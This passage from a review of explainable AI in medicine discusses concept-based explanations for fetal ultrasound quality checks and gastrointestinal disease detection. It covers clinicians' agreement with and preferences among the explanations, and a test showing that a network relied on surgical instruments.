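Six studies in the review used concept-based explanations. In the largest, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model that checks whether an ultrasound image is good enough for measuring a fetus. Its concepts come from professional guidelines and include symmetry, magnification and whether the measuring markers can be placed correctly. A sonographer who is told that an image is not symmetrical understands the term and can scan again.

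Clinicians from six hospitals found the model's explanations useful in 75.0% of cases. In a separate check, two experts agreed with the explanations in 74.2% of cases, so about a quarter were wrong or debatable. The study didn't test whether the feedback led to better scans.

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), another of the six, reports that the five doctors disagreed about which explanations they preferred. One preferred ordinary heatmaps, one wanted PCX's tables of prototypes and concepts, one would choose between two kinds of heatmap depending on the purpose, one wanted a combination, and one wanted no explanations during procedures. The review by Ud Din and colleagues presents the results more favourably, saying that gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps.

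The doctors could identify most of the PCX prototypes as medical findings or parts of the digestive tract, although the method does not label them. They also noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed their own group. One doctor pointed out that computer tools often mistake a polyp for a new one when its appearance changes during a procedure, so the separate group may reflect a weakness of the network.

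Expertise doesn't help in the same way when an explanation conflicts with it. The clinicians in the gestational age study were used to measurements and landmarks, and one complained that the boxes jumped between the back and the front of the skull. A radiologist who rated the tomosynthesis network said parts of its explanations didn't fit the signs radiologists learn, and suggested the computer might process shades of grey differently. That is possible, but the network may also have relied on something irrelevant.

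A mismatch alone isn't enough to tell which it is. Storås and colleagues faced a similar question when one method suggested that their network treated medical instruments as a sign of a normal image, while TCAV found no significant effect. When they pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%. This showed that the instruments influenced the network and that TCAV had missed the effect.
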